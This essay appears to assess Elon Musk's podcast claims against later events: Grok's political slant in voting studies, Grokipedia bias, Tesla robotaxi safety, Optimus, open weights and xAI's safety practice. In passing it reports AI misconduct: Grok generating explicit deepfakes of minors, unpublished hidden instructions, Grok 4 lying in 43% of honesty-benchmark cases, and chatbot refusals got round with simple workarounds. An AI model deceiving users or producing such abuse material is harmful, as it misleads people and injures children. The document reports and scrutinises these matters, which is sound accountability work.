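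Grok also caused a scandal that had little to do with truth. It made explicit deepfakes of minors, which led to investigations in six countries, according to the Elon Musk Podcast's *Grok Scandal, $8 Billion Burn Rate, and Musk's Algorithm Promise*.

### What can be said for xAI

Musk said in May 2025 that xAI would make mistakes but aspired to correct them very quickly, and it mostly did, usually within days. xAI also made a real concession by publishing Grok's prompts. In July, this let outsiders read an instruction not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, and see when xAI deleted it.

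Grok has also continued to contradict its owner. On election day in November 2025, conservatives posted screenshots of Grok advising people to vote for Democrats when shown sample ballots from Virginia and New Jersey. PJ Media (2025) collected these, although its own writer got no specific recommendation for Virginia or New York. A handful of screenshots can't establish how Grok usually answered, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that xAI had made it reliably promote the views of Musk, who was by then a major Republican donor.

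Grok 4.6, made by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), scored 61 on a general index of AI ability in August 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). But the MASK tests found that a high score for ability doesn't make a model honest.

### Measuring Grok's politics

The research studio Convovo, led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, ran a larger test just before the 2026 midterm elections. On 21 October, the researchers asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races. They told the models to name one candidate without hedging, let them search the web, and asked about each race three times. These are the answers, worked out from the counts in 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*:

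| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Other | 24 | 13 |
| Refusal | 375 | 313 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

News reports said that Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time. Those figures count only the answers that named a candidate from one of the two parties. Across all answers, including refusals, the figures are 66% and 75%, which is still lopsided. Both patterns held in most districts that leaned heavily the other way. Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

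The question of whom a stranger should vote for has no true answer, so the study measures slant rather than accuracy. A careful adviser would first ask what the voter cared about. Because the researchers forbade hedging, each model had to supply the voter's values itself, and it supplied much the same ones nearly every time.

OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the developer interface and that ChatGPT refuses such questions. Grok's consumer app also refused, but Parikh got both apps to answer with simple workarounds, and their recommendations largely matched the earlier ones, according to *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026).

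Much of Grok's slant seems to come from its searches. Bot Mutiny reports that Grok's search results included X in 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, alongside nonpartisan sites. When the researchers turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the test can't isolate the effect of searching. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test, in which Grok refused in 27 of 30 cases without web access.

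So Grok may repeat its sources, the weakness Musk complained about in episode #400, but its sources now lean the other way. Begeek also reports that the researchers found extra, hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests. It is unclear how these instructions affect its recommendations, but publishing a system prompt is a weaker safeguard if the model also receives unpublished instructions.

Vice President JD Vance has said that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, replies that Musk is the one who has been caught doing it. That is a fair description of 2025, but Convovo's numbers also give Vance some support, since GPT was at least as one-sided as Grok.

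In episode #400, Fridman wondered whether something like Community Notes could challenge Wikipedia, and Musk answered that Wikipedia is "very hierarchical" (1:46:34). xAI launched a rival to Wikipedia, Grokipedia, in October 2025. Its articles are written by Grok, which a single company controls, rather than through the Community Notes method that Musk had praised.

Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians with Wikipedia's. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. The same was true for only about half of Democrats. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, biographies of more conservative politicians seemed to have more conservative authors on both sites, but the effect was about twice as steep on Grokipedia.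 Grokipedia gave no extra help to Republicans whose races had attracted money from Musk's political action committee.

Posztos concludes that Grokipedia exaggerates the spectrum in both directions instead of favoring a party. That is probably right about the two ends, but Grokipedia also appears to shift the middle to the right. If about half of Democrats' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, the two sites match at roughly the typical Democrat, not at the political center, so a centrist's biography would also read as more conservative on Grokipedia. The comparison can't show which site is closer to the truth, because it measures them only against each other.

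## Self-driving, robots, open models and oversight: what Musk said and what followed

The first list of Musk's mistakes that Fridman got from Grok was mostly missed deadlines (1:47:23). Musk did not contest it. He admitted that he was "pathologically optimistic on schedule" (1:54:38) and then offered a defence, but its key word is missing from the podcast's transcript: "while I am sometimes late, I always [inaudible] in the end".

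### Self-driving cars

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. At Level 4, the car drives itself within set limits, such as one city in decent weather, and must reach a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. In #252, Fridman asked when Tesla would reach Level 4. Musk said it was "looking quite likely that it will be next year", meaning 2022.

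Musk thought a self-driving car needed cameras and neural networks (software that learns from examples) because people drive with eyes and brains, and roads are built for that. "That's the only way," he said. The software turns the large volume of raw pixel data from eight cameras into what Musk called a "vector space", a compact model of the positions and movements of the cars, people, lane lines and traffic lights in the scene. Once the car has an accurate vector space, he said, deciding how to steer is similar to playing a video game such as *Grand Theft Auto*. He considered building the vector space much harder.

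A self-driving car needs memory. If a truck hides children who were about to cross in front of it, the car has to remember them and predict where they will come out. The car also needs consistent timing. A constant delay of 150 milliseconds between camera and brakes does little harm, because the software can allow for it. An unpredictable extra delay of up to 100 milliseconds is worse, since a car at 60 miles per hour travels almost nine feet in that time.

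In 2021 Tesla's networks labelled individual pixels ("probably car") and passed this "giant bag of points" to hand-written code, which assembled the points into objects. Musk wanted a network to do that step too. He was right about the direction, and Tesla went further than he had described. By episode #400 it was training a system to go straight from video to steering, "photons in, controls out", and in early 2024 it replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with one network. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, took a different approach. It uses laser and radar sensors as well as cameras, and its cars have driven passengers with nobody at the wheel since 2020.

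Musk got his date by extrapolating a trend. Drivers testing Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, had to intervene less and less often, and he projected when the car would become safer than an average human. In July 2025, a tracker run by Tesla drivers showed a critical disengagement, where the driver steps in to prevent danger, about every 340 miles, according to Fortune (2025). An average American has a crash about every 500,000 miles, by one estimate in Fortune (2026). Getting from 340 to 500,000 takes between ten and eleven doublings, which would take under three years if the software gets twice as good every three months, and more than ten years if each doubling takes a year. This comparison overstates the gap, because many of those disengagements would not have ended in a crash. So the trend Musk saw in 2021 could be real and still give no particular reason to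 expect success in 2022.

It did not come in 2022. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because FSD could drive straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane, among other faults, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The agency opened another investigation in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that FSD had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes.

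Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with 10 to 12 cars and a human monitor in each. In August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the monitors appeared to be gone. Tesla counted 380,000 miles without a monitor by late July and a million by 3 September, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

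In October, Musk wrote on X that the race with Waymo in Austin "was never a real contest". Tesla's cars had driven 438,000 miles there in a week, compared with 406,000 for Waymo's. Lambert (2026) points out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that these figures compare Tesla's best week with Waymo's weekly average for the spring. Nationwide, Waymo was driving 3.9 million miles a week and Tesla 558,000.

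If this service counts as Level 4, Musk was about four years late. Counting it is generous to him, because he and Fridman had been talking about people testing FSD in their own cars and whether they would be able to read a book on the way. Tesla still sells FSD for private cars as "Supervised". In October 2026, it said the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, might reach customers by the end of the year, but Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, reports that buyers would not be able to use it.

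Tesla's cars now drive themselves on cameras alone, which many engineers doubted was possible. On 2 December 2026 the company announced 10 million autonomous miles, about a year and a half after its first rides. Kothari writes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo needed ten years for its first 10 million. However, Tesla did not say whether its total included supervised miles, and it started when the technology was much further along than when Waymo began.

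### Are the cars safe enough?

In episode #252, Musk said he wanted the risk of injury with self-driving to be two or three times lower than with a human driver before he would say "it's okay to go".

Tesla's best evidence that it has met this standard is its first robotaxi safety report, which the Chinese news site DoNews summarized in an automatically generated brief. By 18 October 2026 the cars had driven 4.99 million kilometers (3.1 million miles) with no injuries. Human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes over that distance. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If the cars' true injury rate were a third of the human rate, they would have had three such crashes on average, and the chance of having none would be about 5%, or less if the true rate were higher. Taken at face value, the report suggests that Tesla has reached the safer end of Musk's range.

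Tesla's comparison is hard to take at face value because the company counted its own crashes and published the comparison itself, and its cars operate in chosen areas, where driving may be easier than average. Figures that include minor crashes look much worse. Fortune reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin by February 2026, mostly with monitors aboard. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about four by Tesla's own benchmark, or 1.6 by the stricter one. Both sets of figures can be accurate, because a car may have many minor crashes without hurting anyone, and the software has changed since February.

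*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) is a more recent criticism, from a newsletter hostile to Tesla. It argues from NHTSA's reports that crashes have grown faster than miles driven, both for the robotaxis and for supervised FSD. It also counts five interventions by remote operators and questions whether the cars are at Level 4. That depends on what the operators did. A Level 4 car can take advice from a remote human once it has safely stopped, but it can't depend on one to stay safe.

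Waymo has stronger evidence. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Waymo's rate is roughly a third of the human rate, but this comparison covers all crashes, not injuries specifically.

One of Musk's forecasts failed more plainly. In #400 he said cars with Hardware 3, the computer Tesla installed from 2019, would be able to drive better than a human on 100 watts (2:08:51). In January 2025 he told investors that Tesla would have to replace that computer for everyone who had bought FSD. The cars as sold could not deliver what those customers had paid for.

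### Optimus and the end of work

Musk's first forecast for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, came true. He expected "a decent prototype" toward the end of 2022, and that September a prototype walked across a stage and waved, though it was unimpressive next to Boston Dynamics' acrobatic robots.

In #400 Musk said he wanted Optimus to thread a needle just by looking. He thought this was "maybe a year" away, but reminded Fridman that he was optimistic about time (2:11:51). Two months later Tesla published a video of Optimus folding a shirt, and Musk said the robot could not yet do that autonomously. At a Tesla event in October 2024, robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people controlled them remotely, at least in part. A remotely controlled demonstration shows that a robot's motors and fingers can do a task, but not whether its AI could control them.

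By October 2026 Tesla had begun early production of Optimus in Fremont, California, on a line meant to make a million robots a year. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk expected to take at least another year to reach that rate and to start delivering robots to outside customers around the end of 2027. The AI was unfinished, and Musk agreed that the hand was the main hardware problem, because fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but still survive constant wear. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Tesla disclosed no output, orders or revenue for Optimus. In early December Musk was still aiming for large-scale production around the last quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*.

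The delay is partly due to a lack of training data, which is a weakness in an argument Musk made in both episodes. He called Tesla's cars robots on four wheels and expected the work on them to carry over to a robot with arms and legs. Some of it, such as object recognition, probably has. But Tesla's customers supplied the driving data by using their cars, and nobody has a similar fleet of humanoid robots collecting data on tasks such as holding a screwdriver. Tesla's answer is an "Optimus Academy", where between 10,000 and 20,000 of its own robots would learn by repeating tasks.

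Musk also predicted that Optimus would cost less than a car to make (2:11:02), since it is much lighter and has fewer actuators, the motors that move its parts. In #252, he had said that at high volume the cost of any product approaches the value of its raw materials plus the license fees for any intellectual property. That gives a minimum cost, but not a date when a manufacturer will get close to it. The yearly cost to a buyer also depends on how long the robot lasts, and Musk said one problem to solve was making sure it doesn't wear out after a month. At an invented price of $25,000, a robot would cost $5,000 a year if it lasted five years and $300,000 a year if it lasted a month. The forecast may well come true, but nobody outside Tesla can check it without production figures.

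Musk's boldest prediction about robots, in #252, was that work would become optional "many years in the future" because robots would take over dangerous and boring jobs. He said society would need "some kind of universal basic income", a regular payment to everyone, but did not say who would pay for it. Robots that make goods cheaply bring income to their owners, so whether everyone else could afford to stop working would depend on taxes and politics as much as on Tesla's engineering.

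### Releasing Grok's weights

Fridman asked in #400 whether open-sourcing AI could stop one company from dominating AGI (1:23:15). Musk said he was "generally in favor of open sourcing", perhaps after a delay of "six months even" (1:24:53). Open-sourcing a language model usually means publishing its weights, the numbers set in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run and modify the model.

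By the end of 2025 xAI had released two sets of weights:

- **Grok-1**, in March 2024, about four months after the chatbot's launch. This was the raw model, before xAI had trained it to hold conversations.
- **Grok 2.5**, in August 2025, about a year after xAI launched Grok 2. The license restricted its use for training other AI models.

Musk said in August 2025 that Grok 3 would be open-sourced in about six months, a year after its launch. He had kept to his six-month delay once, and then it roughly doubled. xAI has been more open than OpenAI was for most of this period, but it kept its best models closed, as OpenAI does. Musk had complained to Fridman about OpenAI's secrecy.

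Musk also acknowledged that a release reveals little. He described the weights as a giant file of numbers and said most of the software work was in choosing the training data (1:28:40). Neither release included that data. Outsiders could study how Grok-1 behaved, but they could not judge whether xAI was building a truth-seeking AI without knowing which sources it had preferred.

The case against open release is that nobody can reverse it. A company can correct a chatbot on its own servers within hours, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep the faulty version and train away its safeguards. A six-month delay would help with dangers that show up in ordinary use, but less with those that appear only once people modify the model. Musk answered that really deep intelligence needs far more computing power than a PC in a basement has, but he qualified this with "at least not yet".

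### A referee for AI companies

When Fridman asked how xAI could avoid turning AGI into a race, Musk proposed "an objective third party who can be like a referee" (1:16:42). The referee would go into the leading companies, see what they were doing, and voice concerns publicly, even if it had no power to enforce rules. Musk gave the example of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 and then warned about AI, and asked who would voice the concerns now that Hinton was gone.

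Musk's idea of a referee responds to a real problem. Employees who speak publicly about what a lab is doing risk their jobs, while former employees can speak but their knowledge soon goes out of date. A referee could stay informed and still speak publicly, but it would need a legal right of access so that companies couldn't shut it out when they had something to hide. The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in the same month as episode #400, comes fairly close to Musk's idea. It tests leading models and publishes some of its findings, but it has depended on companies to grant access voluntarily.

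Musk later supported stronger oversight. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, submit to yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In August 2024 Musk wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Musk's support is the best evidence that he meant what he said about oversight, because the law would have applied to xAI.

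In July 2025, the European Union published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with its AI law. Musk's company xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, saying that other parts of the code would harm innovation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, but Meta did not sign any of it.

### xAI's own safety practice

In May 2024 xAI and other companies each promised to publish a safety framework, a document that says which risks a company will test for and what results would stop a release. xAI published a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for a revision, and finished the framework in August. By then it had released Grok 4 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission, and xAI published a report in August.

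To limit the risk of losing control of its AI, xAI said in the framework that it would release a model only if it lied in less than half of the cases on the MASK honesty benchmark. Grok 4 lied in 43% of them, so it passed. xAI deserves some credit for setting a numerical limit, which outsiders can check more easily than the vague promises in many such documents. But one half is a very loose limit for any company, especially one whose founder expects truthfulness to keep AI safe.

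The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave xAI a D in its safety index in July 2025 and again that December. OpenAI got a C and then a C+, and Anthropic got a C+ both times. The institute has little reason to be hostile to Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015.

### Did Musk speed up the race?

In March 2023 Musk signed the institute's open letter, which asked all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI about two weeks earlier. Critics concluded that he wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up. In #400, minutes after proposing the referee, he said xAI had trained Grok on 8,000 chips and would more than double its computing power every couple of months (1:23:28). In 2024 the company built a data center with 100,000 newer chips in 122 days.

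Musk had answered the charge in July 2023. He said he would pause advanced AI development if he could, but did not think a pause was realistic, so he would build an AI that he hoped would be good. A company can consistently want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone, because stopping alone would leave the field to its competitors. Axios reported that Musk, Altman and Hassabis backed Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, when he called for a slowdown in September 2026.

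But wanting everyone to stop does not justify joining the race unless xAI is also safer than its competitors, by enough to make up for the extra pressure it puts on them. Musk had reasoned the same way about Google when he helped found OpenAI, and he now regards OpenAI as part of the danger. Published evidence from 2025 indicates that xAI was less careful than OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI could still improve, and its effect on the pace may have been small, since Google and OpenAI were already competing hard, but neither point shows that its entry made anyone safer.

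A joint slowdown would also need more than the referee Musk described to Fridman, who could only voice concerns. If the companies agreed to limit training and one cheated, the referee might expose the cheating but could not stop it. The others would then have to decide whether to keep to the agreement while a rival pulled ahead.
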